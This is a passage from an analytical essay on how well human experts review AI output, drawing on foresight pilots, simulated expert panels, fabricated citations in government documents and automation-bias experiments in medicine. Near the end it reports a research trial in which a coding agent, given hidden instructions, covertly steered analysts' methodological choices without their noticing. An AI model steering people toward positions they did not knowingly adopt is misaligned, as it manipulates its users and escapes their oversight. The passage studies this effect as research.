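- changes in the structure of the answers that defeated the tool's purpose
- the credibility and usefulness of the information

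They concluded that the tool is better suited to assisting experts than to automating the work for non-experts. An expert can recognise a doubtful answer, check it and ask a better question, while a non-expert may trust the text because it is fluent.

This is a reasonable inference from the errors, but the team did not test it. They did not compare the reviewed output with unreviewed output, or with what officials produced using the tool alone. It is also unclear how many errors the evaluators missed. GPT-4 is several generations old, so its error rate is a poor guide to that of current models. The readiness scores are a more lasting warning, because a better model can still apply different criteria if nobody specifies which ones to use.

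The team's proposed changes would make reviewing easier. At each step, the assistant would state what it had understood and what it was about to do, repeat the country and domain, cite its sources, and remind the user to verify articles and facts. A user who read "I will now list startups in the United States" could correct a wrong country before the assistant produced the list. The designers would also set fixed scoring criteria and disclose them in advance.

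The team also worries that people may not believe the scenarios even after these repairs. The tool produces different futures each time it runs, and a decision-maker who sees too many may stop believing any of them. People may also accept a scenario less readily from a tool than from a process in which they took part and learned something.

### Faster scenarios in an Australian state government

Picavet, Maroni and colleagues (2025), in *Human–Machine Collaboration for Strategy Foresight*, report on a pilot in which an Australian state government used large language models in its strategic foresight. They found that AI could improve scenario generation and process data more efficiently, but human expertise remained essential for validation and oversight. They recommend developing such tools iteratively, involving stakeholders and keeping the process transparent, so that people trust the results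 and can use them.

The pilot's best-known figures appear in *Outsmarting uncertainty*, a page on which QUT, an Australian university, promotes the research to business leaders. It reports that the pilot used 60–70% fewer staff hours across preparation, data collection, analysis and synthesis, cost about 60% less, and produced eight scenarios instead of the traditional four. This saving is several times the 10–15% in the OECD and Forum survey, but the two figures are hard to compare because the survey figure describes people using AI for individual research tasks, while the Australian team redesigned a whole process around it.

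Experts had two roles in this process. Subject specialists validated the outputs and put them in context (human-in-the-loop). For high-volume tasks such as removing duplicates, experts supervised (human-over-the-loop). The software identified passages with the same meaning, and QUT reports that this cut the manual work of extracting information by 95.2%. Most of that work was probably tedious, but automating it could also remove useful information. If a similar tool merged "farmers are drilling more wells" with "farmers are drilling deeper wells" in the water ministry's scan, the ministry would lose a sign that the water table is falling, and an expert who saw only the merged entry would have no reason to object.

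The savings also leave less time for each scenario. If four scenarios used to take 100 staff hours, each took 25. With 60–70% fewer hours and twice as many scenarios, the team would spend about four to five hours on each, a fall of 80–85%. This does no harm if the team cut only copying, sorting and typing. But if it also cut the time specialists spent debating each scenario's logic, it will know each scenario less well.

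The university's figures measure hours, cost and volume but do not compare quality. Eight scenarios are more useful than four only if the extra ones differ in ways that matter for the plan. A government could test this by asking planners whether the larger set helped them find a weakness they had missed with the smaller one.

QUT advises organisations to make creative use of hallucinations, the false statements that models produce, for instance to explore extreme outcomes. This makes some sense for scenarios, where an invented event can be a good test of a plan, but it makes the reviewer's job more delicate. If a model invents a river diversion and a treaty that supposedly allows it, for example, the reviewer has to keep the diversion and remove the treaty. Readers also have to be able to tell which parts of the text she checked as facts.

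A project on the future of recycling systems for the Swedish municipality of Borås involved people earlier, while the scenarios were being written. The researchers used it to try out a workshop method, presented in *Co-Creating the Future with AI*, that uses generative AI to make scenario writing more participatory. Participants who help create a scenario know why it contains what it does, so they are better able to challenge it than someone who receives eight finished texts.

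### Panels in which the model also plays the experts

Other researchers have asked whether AI can also take over the experts' role. In the Delphi method, experts answer the same questions over several rounds and can revise their views after seeing the group's answers. *An LLM-based Delphi Study to Predict GenAI Evolution* (2025) replaces the human respondents with a language model. Simulated respondents don't get tired, as people often do in long Delphi studies, but the reported limitations include the model's knowledge cutoff, its biases and its sensitivity to initial conditions.

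In *AI-Simulated Expert Panels for Socio-Technical Scenarios and Decision Guidance*, Ross and Ross (2026) simulated almost every person in a scenario project. They applied their method to Germany's energy transition up to 2050, using a single model, Gemini 3 Flash Preview, for all the roles.

The model starts by simulating five experts, on policy, technology, infrastructure, society and the international context. Under its instructions, they must argue, criticise each other and avoid agreeing too quickly, but still reach one conclusion on each item. They settled on 15 factors, such as public acceptance and the role of hydrogen, each with three possible states. Then they scored how strongly each state of one factor supports or hinders each state of another, on a scale from −3 to +3, and gave a confidence level for each score. With 15 factors, this requires 15 × 14 × 9 = 1,890 scores. A human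 panel would need more than 31 hours even at one minute per score, which helps explain why researchers want to automate the process.

The next stage, known as cross-impact balance analysis, uses the scores to find futures that hold together. For each factor, a program adds up the support that each possible state gets from the current states of all the other factors:

support for state l of factor j = Σ C(i → j, l), summed over every other factor i

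Here C is the panel's score for how factor i, in its current state, affects state l. A scenario is consistent if, for every factor, no alternative state scores higher than the current one.

In an invented example about the water ministry, energy is expensive, rainfall has dropped sharply, and farms' demand for water can be low, medium or high.

| | Low demand | Medium demand | High demand |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
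| Expensive energy | +2 | 0 | −2 |
| Severe loss of rainfall | −1 | 0 | +2 |
| Total support | +1 | 0 | 0 |

Only low demand is consistent with the rest of this scenario. If an expert objects that farmers would irrigate much more in a drought and raises the +2 to +3, high demand also reaches +1, and both are then consistent. This one change adds a future that the ministry would otherwise not have considered. An expert who reviews only the finished scenarios would have to notice that this future was missing.

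Ross and Ross then ran the German model 10,000 times with random variations. The variations were larger where the simulated experts had been less confident, and they grew towards 2050. Ten simulated stakeholders, including industry, consumers, labour unions and environmental groups, picked a favourite from the resulting pathways. Each gave its own weights to criteria such as feasibility and fairness, and the ranking used the average of the weighted scores.

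Finally, three simulated modellers turned the chosen pathway into figures, such as a carbon price for each period. They reviewed the resulting table, overrode values that seemed implausible and repeated this until they agreed. People could have intervened at any point, and Ross and Ross recommend this for some uses, but in the German example the simulated panels ran the process on their own, so no human reviewed the figures before they were approved.

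Simulated review can catch some mistakes. In Ma and Zhang's experiments, programs corrected a few of another model's wrong answers to mathematics questions. An argument between characters may also raise a consideration that a single answer would have missed. But the characters here all use the same model and share its errors, so their agreement is much weaker evidence than agreement among five human experts with separate careers.

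The instructions also shaped the result, because the stakeholder panel had to prefer pathways that reach net zero by 2050 and could choose another kind only if it could justify an exception. That premise may be sensible, since German policy aims for net zero by 2045, but it means the panel's choice of a net-zero pathway is not evidence that stakeholders would want one. In the chosen pathway, policy becomes stricter in 2045 because of a random transition in that run, but someone who reads only the final narrative could easily mistake the date for a considered forecast by energy experts.

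Ross and Ross answer some of these concerns by keeping complete transcripts, more than 250,000 words, so that anyone can trace every score and decision. Human panels rarely leave such a record, and Ross and Ross rightly point out that these panels have their own faults, including small hand-picked groups, dominant individuals and unrecorded dissent. But at 250 words a minute, reading the transcripts once would take almost 17 hours, without checking anything. Under this method, experts audit judgments instead of making them, a shift that practitioners in the OECD and Forum survey complained about.

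Ross and Ross do not compare their simulated panel with a human one, so the German example shows that the process can produce usable inputs for energy models, but not that those inputs are as good as those of real experts. They suggest that the method could give poorer regions access to scenario work they could not otherwise afford, and let policymakers see in days how a different mix of stakeholders might change the outcome. The method seems well suited to rehearsing a debate, but it can't supply the consent of the people it imitates. A farmers' union would have good reason to complain if it learned that a model had represented it in the water ministry's deliberations.

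In *Agent-Supported Foresight for AI Systemic Risks*, Fröhling, Giaconia and colleagues (2026) propose using AI agents to widen the range of consequences considered, while human experts judge them. They observe that impact assessments often stress near-term risks because human judgment gets worse over longer horizons. This is a good reason to let agents suggest distant consequences that experts would not have thought of, but it also makes the experts' task difficult, because they have to judge the suggestions about which their intuition is least reliable.

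### Invented references in government documents

Checking that cited works exist is one of the easiest parts of reviewing an AI draft, yet governments have published documents without doing it. *Fake citations, nonexistent studies* (Bhattacharya, 2026) collects five cases in which AI hallucinations embarrassed governments after generated text or citations got into official or quasi-official documents.

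South Africa's draft National AI Policy is a particularly awkward example, given its subject. The government withdrew the draft in 2026. *We Didn't Interrogate the Bibliography* (Whitehead, 2026) reported in September how the responsible minister, Solly Malatsi, explained the failure. His admission gave the article its title. By then, the new draft was being delayed until March 2027. The department lost more than half a year, although a junior official could have looked up 100 references in five hours, at three minutes each.

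A false reference can also damage a document that is otherwise sound. In *Credibility is the real challenge facing South Africa's AI policy* (2026), Malisa-van der Walt argues that the revised draft has to win back public trust. Readers who discover an invented source reasonably wonder what else nobody checked. The minister's words suggest that the people who approved the draft concentrated on the policy itself and assumed the reference list was correct. This shortcut is often tolerable when a person wrote the text, because an author who cites an article has usually at least seen it, but a reviewer can't assume this about a generated text.

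A US case shows why deleting false references may not be enough. According to *The Footnotes Were the New Part* (2026), from the journalism site Crosscheck, a federal judge found that the Department of Health and Human Services had based its teen pregnancy policy on citations that do not exist. Fabricated citations don't by themselves prove that a model wrote them. Crosscheck argues that these appeared exactly where the law required evidence and none was available. If so, a reviewer who removed them would have left the policy without its legal support and could not have found real sources to replace them, so the correct response was to reconsider the policy.

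In this case a court identified the problem after the department had acted. An internal reviewer could have raised it earlier, but only if she had the authority to delay a policy because of problems in its footnotes. A rule that every reference must exist is easy to write and automate. It would have caught the invented Brazilian article, but not the startups from the wrong country or the readiness scores with shifting criteria.

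### How convincing citizens find AI-written foresight

Foresight reports also have readers outside government, who see neither the drafts nor the review. *When GenAI writes public foresight reports* (2025) tests how authorship affects whether citizens find a government foresight report convincing and are willing to read it. The researchers recruited 307 participants online and preregistered the experiment, recording their plan in advance to make it harder to pick a favourable result afterwards.

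They examined both the actual author of a text and the author participants believed it had. A reader may distrust a report labelled as AI-written even if an expert wrote every word, or accept a generated report because it carries a ministry's name. A difference caused by the text would give a ministry a reason to change how it writes, while one caused by the label would concern what it tells the public about its use of AI.

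Neither kind of difference measures the quality of the foresight. A citizen who finds the water ministry's report convincing hasn't checked its rainfall data, and good prose can make a weak scenario more persuasive. If the ministry used such ratings to judge its experts' review, it would reward them for polishing the text even if they had missed errors in it.

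## Experiments where the right answer is known

To find out whether reviewers fix more errors than they add, researchers need cases with known answers. They usually collect cases such as patient histories with a confirmed diagnosis, then compare the judgments of people alone, an AI system alone, and people who see the AI's output before they decide. Some of the outputs are wrong, either because the system made mistakes or because the researchers planted errors. The researchers can then measure how people respond to right and wrong advice, which a foresight team can rarely do in its own work.

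### Choosing the baseline

If people do better with AI advice than without it, researchers call this augmentation. They speak of synergy only if the combination also outperforms the AI alone. The two standards can lead to opposite verdicts on the same experiment. In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (2024), Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone discuss a study that used the same interface and an equally accurate AI for different tasks, with these results for two of them:

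| Task | People alone | AI alone | People with AI | Change from people alone (points) | Change from the better of the two (points) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% | +14 | −4 |
| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% | +9 | +9 |

With the hotel reviews, the AI's advice raised people's accuracy by 14 points, but accepting every AI answer without review would have raised it by another four. Participants changed more of the AI's right answers to wrong ones than wrong answers to right ones. An organisation that already has the AI's output and is deciding whether to pay for a review needs to compare the reviewed answers with the AI's answers alone. Comparing them with the answers of people working without the AI is useful only for deciding whether to give staff the AI.

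In the bird task, people alone did better than the AI alone, and the two together did better than either. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI.

The better-of-two standard is a little too strict for the combination, because researchers pick the better of the expert and the model after seeing both scores. A manager has to choose between them in advance and may choose wrongly.

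### Pooled results from hundreds of experiments

The 2024 paper pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. It expresses each as Hedges' g, the difference between two average scores divided by the spread (standard deviation) of the scores. People with AI scored 0.64 higher than people alone. If scores follow a bell curve, the average person with AI would do better than about 74% of people without it. But people with AI scored 0.23 lower than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI. In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after receiving the AI's input, so most of the evidence concerns something close to review.

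Where people outperformed the AI, combining the two improved performance by 0.46 over people alone, but where the AI outperformed people, combining them reduced performance by 0.54 relative to the AI alone.

The combination lost 0.27 in decision tasks, where participants chose from a fixed set of options, but gained 0.19 in creation tasks, where they produced something open-ended such as a text or image. The gain could easily be due to chance because there were only 34 results for creation tasks, although the difference between the two types of task was statistically significant.

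Writing a scenario is a creation task, but an expert at a review gate who receives four finished scenarios and approves or rejects each one is making decisions. Her position is closer to that of the people judging hotel reviews than to that of the participants in the creation experiments, who made the content themselves with the AI's help. The results of those experiments therefore don't show that review works well for scenarios.

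Most of these experiments used AI that was not generative. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis for generative AI, using almost entirely different studies.

| | 2024 analysis | 2026 analysis |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI studied | Mostly non-generative | Generative |
| Results pooled | 370 | 1,955 |
| People with AI, compared with people alone | +0.64 | +0.53 |
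| People with AI, compared with the better of the two | −0.23 | −0.35 |

The loss looks larger in the newer studies, but the margins of error overlap. Without eight outlying experiments, the loss shrinks to 0.20. Only 171 of the 1,955 results (9%) came from experiments that also measured the AI alone, so most of this research can't show whether people improved on the AI's own performance.

People and AI did better together when they handled different parts of a task. This would favour having a model summarise sources and an expert choose the question, rather than having both answer the same question. Vaccaro and colleagues call the finding exploratory, because studies that divide the work may also differ in other ways.

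*AutoAnalysis* is itself a case of experts reviewing AI output. AI agents found the papers, decided which to include and extracted the figures, and the researchers checked samples of 30 papers at each step. A second agent, built on another company's model, also checked 30 papers and found no errors in the averages, standard deviations or sample sizes. This is reassuring, but finding no errors in 30 papers is compatible with errors in up to about 9.5% of all the papers, even if the second agent never misses one.

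A medical trial shows the same gap between augmentation and synergy. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) tested whether access to GPT-4 helps physicians diagnose written cases. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* reports that 50 physicians took part, and that those with GPT-4 scored 76%, compared with 74% for those with only conventional resources. GPT-4 alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians with only conventional resources.

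In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026) tested more deliberate collaboration, in which the AI gave either a first or a second opinion. *AI Consilium* (2026) reports that both arrangements did better than conventional resources, but the collaboration did not clearly beat the AI alone.

### More willing to use AI, and less accurate

Letting people change an AI's answers can make them more willing to use it but can also make the answers worse. In *Putting a human in the loop*, Sele and Chugunova (2024) found both effects in an online experiment with 292 participants, just over half of them students at ETH Zurich.

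The participants predicted the percentile ranks of 20 American high-school students in a national mathematics test. They saw nine facts about each student, including the family's socio-economic status and the student's favourite subject. Before each block of five students, they chose whether to receive estimates from a statistical model or from another person. Sele and Chugunova told them that both sources were off by 15 to 20 percentiles on average, and selected human estimates within two percentiles of the model's. Participants therefore had no reason to prefer either source for its accuracy.

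The study randomly assigned 108 participants to submit the estimate unchanged and 184 to a human-in-the-loop group that could adjust it. The estimate was already in the answer box, so approving it took no effort. Participants could earn up to 15 Swiss francs for an accurate prediction but received no feedback during the experiment.

Participants who had to submit the model's estimate unchanged chose to use the model 66% of the time, compared with 73% for those who could adjust it. Those who could adjust it were also more confident in their predictions (48 out of 100, compared with 41), but their average error was larger, at 18.0 percentiles compared with 17.4. The loss is small, about 3%, but a review that makes the work even slightly worse is hard to justify as quality control.

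The participants changed 63% of the estimates, by about 11 percentiles each time, so rubber-stamping doesn't explain the result. A supervisor who saw only the override rate would have thought they were diligent.

The reviewers were also slightly worse at dealing with the largest errors. They changed the least accurate quarter of estimates, which were off by at least 26 percentiles, 60% of the time, compared with 64% for the others, and made smaller changes to them. Sele and Chugunova conclude that the reviewers failed to act as an "emergency brake".

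The task itself probably explains much of this failure. The participants saw the same information as the model, so even the most attentive reviewer could not have known that a student with an unpromising profile had done brilliantly in the test. The hydrologist who knows about the valley's unreported wells is better placed to correct a model. Sele and Chugunova acknowledge that experts might make better adjustments, but add that experts might also rely less on good recommendations.

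At the end, the participants rated how often a human should monitor algorithms that make important decisions. The average was 75 on a scale from 0 (never) to 100 (always). Promising expert review may therefore make a ministry's staff more willing to use AI and more confident in the results, whether or not the review improves their accuracy.

### Advice that matches what people already believe

Sele and Chugunova's participants were equally likely to change estimates from either source, but they changed the model's by slightly less, which is a mild form of automation bias. In decisions about people, the content of the advice may matter more than its source. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2023), in *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*, distinguished blanket deference to machines from "selective adherence", or following advice when it fits a stereotype.

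In the first experiment, participants received a prediction of a teacher's performance that contradicted other evidence about the teacher. Some learned that it came from an algorithm and others that it came from a human expert. The first group did not follow the prediction more often than the second, which suggests that people don't defer to a prediction just because a machine made it.

The second experiment confirmed this and also varied the teacher's ethnic background. Participants were more inclined to accept a prediction of poor performance when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority. The source of the prediction, algorithm or person, again made no significant difference.

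Alon-Barkat and Busuioc found no selective adherence in a third experiment, with Dutch civil servants. They ran it shortly after a scandal over a discriminatory algorithm that Dutch authorities had used on childcare benefit claims, and they suggest that the scandal had made officials more alert to the problem. If they are right, officials can avoid the bias.

Other evidence also suggests that bad advice does harm whatever its source. In a medical experiment by Gaube and colleagues, described in *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026), people wrote all the advice, but the researchers labelled some of it as coming from an AI. Inaccurate advice lowered accuracy under either label.

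Police officers showed a similar preference for advice that agreed with them. In *'Just like I thought'* (2023), Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen gave Dutch officers recommendations from a mock predictive policing system. The officers followed those that matched their professional intuition, and explaining the recommendations did not affect their trust. Officers who rely on intuition in this way may well reject faulty recommendations, but they will also tend to reject sound ones that could correct their own mistakes.

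### Professionals who were told that the AI discriminates

European law relies partly on human oversight to prevent discrimination by AI. In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (2024), Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested whether it does. They first had 528 people in Italy and Germany add up numbers for five minutes and play a game in which they could repay borrowed money or keep it. The researchers therefore knew how each "applicant" had performed as a worker and as a borrower.

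The researchers trained several models on these results. The "fair" models ignored gender and nationality, while the "generic" ones used both and favoured men strongly and Germans to a lesser extent. Then 1,411 professionals in human resources and banking each chose between 12 pairs of applicants for a job or a loan. About a third worked without AI, a third with a fair model and a third with a generic one. The researchers told the last group that relying on the model might lead them to discriminate.

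Without AI, the professionals tended to favour women and Germans. With the fair model, they no longer favoured women, but their nationality bias remained. With the generic model, they discriminated against women and Italians. Despite the warning, they were no more likely to follow the fair model than the discriminatory one.

They followed the models only loosely, however. Even when the AI gave one applicant a clearly better grade, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, slightly more than the 50% expected by chance. They earned no more than colleagues without AI, and most would have earned significantly more by always following the AI's grades. The AI still influenced them enough to reverse the direction of gender discrimination, though an auditor who saw a 55% agreement rate would probably conclude that it had little influence.

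Gaudeul and colleagues interpret the low agreement as algorithm aversion, a reluctance to follow algorithms, and conclude that the professionals overrode the AI partly to suit their own discriminatory preferences. Their results support a narrower conclusion, that the professionals' stated preferences influenced their choices by about the same amount whether they had a fair model, a generic model or no AI.

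The payments also make the result harder to interpret. The professionals earned more if the applicant they chose had performed well, and the generic models were more accurate in the researchers' tests (just over 91%, versus under 85% for the fair ones). Rejecting discriminatory advice could therefore cost them money. Real employers create similar pressures, and in follow-up interviews with 13 participants, the professionals put their company's interests before their own view of fairness. They also asked for clearer guidance on when to override the AI. A foresight expert reviewing an impact assessment needs the same guidance, because "check the output" could mean looking for wrong figures, unfair treatment of a region, or both.

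### Doctors given wrong advice by a language model

A language model can support a wrong answer with a fluent argument. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025) reports a randomized trial of how doctors respond to such answers. The 44 participants were all registered in Pakistan and had completed 20 hours of training on what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the answers critically.

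Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o as well as conventional resources. The recommendations were error-free for half of the physicians, while the researchers had planted errors in three of the six for the other half. Three physicians scored the reasoning without knowing which group each answer came from.

| | Advice right in all six cases | Advice wrong in three of six cases |
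| --- | --- | --- |
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% |
| First-choice diagnosis correct | 90.5% | 76.1% |

After statistical adjustment, the differences were 14.0 and 18.3 percentage points. Using the AI was optional, and NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that about 70% of participants in both groups consulted it.

The figures in the right-hand column understate the harm from wrong advice because they average three cases with wrong advice and three with right advice. If the second group did as well as the first when its advice was right, it must have scored about 62% on the three cases with wrong advice, on both measures. Its physicians would then have chosen the wrong diagnosis in about 38% of those cases, compared with fewer than 10% of the cases with right advice.

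The trial had no group without AI, so it can't show whether wrong advice was worse than none. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes a study of 223 health professionals that made this comparison. Correct AI support helped them a great deal, but they were significantly less accurate with incorrect support than with none.

Nor did the trial include untrained physicians. The training clearly did not make the participants immune, but it may have reduced the damage.

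ChatGPT-4o is now an old model, and newer ones make fewer mistakes. This affects how often a doctor will see a wrong recommendation more than how she will respond to one. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) also planted errors in recommendations, using ChatGPT-5.1, but they were testing a remedy, and both of their groups received wrong advice.

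### How much expertise protects

Experience offers some protection against wrong AI suggestions, but much less than one might hope. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, takes its clearest estimate from an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms on a standard scale with the help of what they believed was a new AI product. The suggestions were simulated. The first ten were correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

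| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

When the AI's suggestions were right, the three groups of radiologists were almost equally accurate. When the suggestions were wrong, the most experienced radiologists rated more than twice as many cases correctly as the least experienced, but still got more than half wrong. An organisation that tested its reviewers only on correct AI output would therefore see little reason to pay more for experienced ones.

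Pathologists in *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) were much harder to sway. They judged whether the proportion of tumour cells in a sample was above or below 25%, first alone and then with AI advice. In 560 assessments, they changed their answer to match the AI's only 67 times. Of these changes, 29 corrected an error and 38 replaced a right answer with a wrong one, so they ended with nine more wrong answers than before. Time pressure did not make harmful switches more frequent, but it made the resulting estimates less accurate.

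Committing to an answer before seeing the AI's may have helped the pathologists resist it, but the two experiments differ in too many other ways to be sure.

*Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) gives a more optimistic view of experts. Nine of the studies it covers found automation bias and four did not. All four tested domain experts on tasks that fitted their work, while several of the nine paid online workers to judge matters they had no knowledge of or stake in, such as whether a criminal would reoffend. The survey suggests that much of the bias comes from participants who have no incentive to review the AI's recommendations properly. This is a fair criticism of many laboratory results, but it can't explain the radiologists' results, because they were doing a task from their own profession.

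Expertise can also reduce the benefit of good advice. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, suggestions from language models significantly improved the diagnoses of less experienced physicians but not those of specialists. Biased suggestions markedly reduced the gains. Hayden, Blanco and colleagues (2026) found in *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* that medical students benefited most from AI where their own diagnoses were weakest, but they did not seem able to tell whether its influence was helpful or harmful.

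The people who gain most from an AI are therefore often the least able to catch its errors. The mammogram results suggest that a foresight unit needs senior staff most for reviewing a model's output, even if its junior analysts improve rapidly with the model and seem able to review it themselves.

### What carries over to foresight

These findings apply best to the parts of a foresight project that resemble the experiments, such as checking whether a study supports a summary. Each check is a separate judgment with a right answer, like rating a mammogram. A reviewer of AI summaries may be worse off than the physicians in Pakistan, because the water ministry's expert has three minutes per summary and the physicians had an average of 12.5 minutes per case.

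Researchers can plant a false rainfall figure in a scenario but not a "wrong" future, because most of a scenario has no right answer. The experiments therefore provide little evidence on whether an expert improves a set of scenarios by replacing one. They also treat each case separately, whereas each step of a foresight project builds on the one before. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* makes a similar point about medicine, where most randomized evidence comes from fixed written cases rather than consultations as they unfold.

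Experience may also protect foresight experts less than it protects radiologists, since long-range work seldom provides the quick, clear feedback that Kahneman and Klein consider necessary for reliable intuition. Sele and Chugunova's task resembles long-range forecasting more closely, because participants had to estimate a number from weak evidence and never learned how well they had done. Their many changes did not improve the estimates. However, the participants were students judging teenagers in another country, so the result suggests a risk for expert forecasters but does not show how they would perform.

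The planted errors were also unusually common, affecting 30% of the later mammograms and half of the cases in the Pakistani trial. A ministry's model may be wrong far less often. If reviewers check less carefully when errors are rare, they would catch a smaller share than the doctors did. *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that the size and persistence of automation bias appear to vary with the task, the interface and the person's accountability, so a percentage measured in a hospital can't be assumed to hold in a foresight unit.

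The most practical finding of the 2024 analysis is that combinations of a person and an AI do well when the person alone is better than the AI. Nobody can determine which is better for a scenario set in 2060, but the ministry can find out for some of the scenario's components. It can give its experts and the model the same fifty factual claims from an old scan, or the same questions about next year's reservoir levels, and score both.

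Selective adherence may do more damage in foresight than in the experiments, because horizon scans are meant to find things people do not expect. Suppose the water ministry's hydrologist has believed for years that farms waste most of the valley's water. She will be inclined to accept a summary that lists irrigation as the main source of waste and to spend her limited checking time on one that lists leaking city pipes. If both contain errors, she is more likely to find those in the summary that could have changed her mind.

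## Experiments on judgment calls with no single right answer

Planted errors work for claims that are right or wrong, but much of a foresight project consists of judgment calls. If the model proposes measuring the valley's water use per hectare and the hydrologist accepts, she has made no mistake, but measuring it per tonne of crops would be just as defensible. Researchers can still test whether AI influences such choices by randomly assigning people to an AI that favours one option or the other and comparing their decisions.

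### Measuring influence with a coin flip

An agreement rate of 86% could mean that experts defer to the AI, or that the AI proposes what most of them would have chosen anyway. Assigning the AI's side by coin flip distinguishes these explanations, because its side is then unrelated to the merits of the options. If the AI has no influence, decisions will match its side about half the time.

Suppose a share *d* of decisions go whichever way the AI leans, and people would have made the rest the same way regardless. Half of the rest will match by luck, so

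match rate = d + (1 − d)/2, which gives d = 2 × match rate − 1

At a match rate of 86%, the coin determined 72% of the decisions, assuming nobody picked an option because the AI opposed it. If some people did, the share who followed the AI is higher.

Psychologists used the same idea long before AI agents existed. The Transmitter describes an experiment in which researchers gave estate agents listings with manipulated prices. The estate agents had seven to nine years of experience on average, but they anchored to those prices as heavily as undergraduates did. The students admitted that the price had influenced them, while the estate agents largely denied it and said they had relied on the property's features and their professional judgment.

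Another method is to compare people who see AI advice with people who don't. *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026) does this for clinicians, who can treat a patient with sepsis in many ways. It places the possible treatments on a grid and counts how often clinicians pick one that the AI mentioned, one next to it, or something else. Counting neighboring treatments matters because a clinician may reject the AI's exact suggestion and still end up close to it. But having an AI can also change how fast people work and which options they have time to explore. When a coin flip decides which option the AI favors, everyone has the same AI and only the favored option differs.

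Both methods work without an answer key and can detect influence that a test of accuracy would miss. In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, for example, recommendations changed the kinds of errors participants made but not their overall performance.

### Fifty analysts and a farming cooperative

*Who's Aligned to Whom?* (Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin), a randomized trial published by Anthropic in October 2026, is the most direct test of AI influence on experts' judgment calls. Fifty practitioners of causal inference, the branch of statistics that estimates the effects of a policy or treatment, each worked for about an hour with Claude Code, the company's AI agent for writing and running code.

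The analysts had to advise a fictional farming cooperative called Greenfields, which subsidised a voluntary advisory service for its members. They used data on the farms to estimate what the service achieved, then recommended either extending it to every farm or ending it. The cooperative's board wanted a productivity gain of about 3–4% before it would extend the service, according to *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), an article on the Chinese technology news site IT之家.

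On the way to a recommendation, each analyst had to make four choices. Turner (2026), in *AI advice and expert judgment*, lists the options.

| Choice | Options | Why it can change the estimate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Measure of productivity | Crop yield per hectare, or yield per unit of operating cost | Advice that leads farmers to buy more fertiliser may raise the first and lower the second |
| Comparison method | Levels adjustment, or difference-in-differences | The first compares enrolled farms with others after correcting for known differences, while the second compares how much each group changed over time |
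| Farms covered | Enrolled farms, or the full membership | Farms that volunteered may benefit more than those that did not |
| Weighting | Each farm equally, or by production | Large farms count for more under the second |

For each of these choices, and for the final recommendation, a separate coin flip decided which option the analyst's agent would favour. The agent received its side through hidden instructions, and the analysts did not know it had been assigned one. KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), a German article on the trial, explains that the agent had to stay honest, could not falsify data, and had to change its position if the data clearly contradicted it.

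On the four analytical choices, the analysts sided with the agent in about 172 of 200 decisions (86%). By the formula above, the coin flip determined 72% of the decisions. Herdağdelen and colleagues report the same figure as the difference between the two groups.

The agent also influenced analysts who had already taken a side. KIberblick reports that they switched 60% of the time when the agent contradicted them, 53 points more often than when it agreed, which implies a rate of about 7% when it agreed. These figures are probably based on fewer than 50 decisions, because in 77% of cases the agent stated its preference before the analyst did. Many analysts may not have had an opinion by then.

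The agent rarely explained why a competent analyst might choose the other option, and the analysts often didn't ask. In 39% of decisions, they neither took a position nor asked about alternatives. Research experience, education, self-rated expertise and trust in AI made no reliable difference, according to IT之家. But a trial with 50 people could easily miss a moderate benefit of experience, and experience did help the radiologists who received wrong suggestions about mammograms.

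### What the analysts said about their choices

Afterwards, the analysts remembered most of their decisions accurately, and 52% rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. When Herdağdelen and colleagues asked them to justify their choices, 77% repeated at least one of the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word. Only 15% mentioned the agent in any answer, and none suspected that its preferences had been assigned. Those who had followed the agent every time were as confident in their recommendation as everyone else.

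This doesn't prove that the analysts were unaware of the influence. People persuaded by a good argument naturally repeat it, and when asked why they chose a statistical method, they usually give a reason for the method without saying who suggested it. Herdağdelen and colleagues leave open whether the analysts were persuaded or simply went along. People's opinions of an adviser are also an unreliable guide to its influence. In a September 2026 experiment described in Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026), most participants rated an AI as helpful even when it had secretly steered them towards a worse option.

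The result is more damaging for organisations that rely on written justifications. Suppose the water ministry asks its hydrologist to explain why she accepted each of the model's choices. She might write a clear, technically sound paragraph whether she had thought about the question for an hour or read the model's reasons a minute earlier. Turner, a data scientist, similarly argues that when people are asked to disclose how much they relied on AI, their answers give an incomplete picture of its influence.

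### How early choices settle the final recommendation

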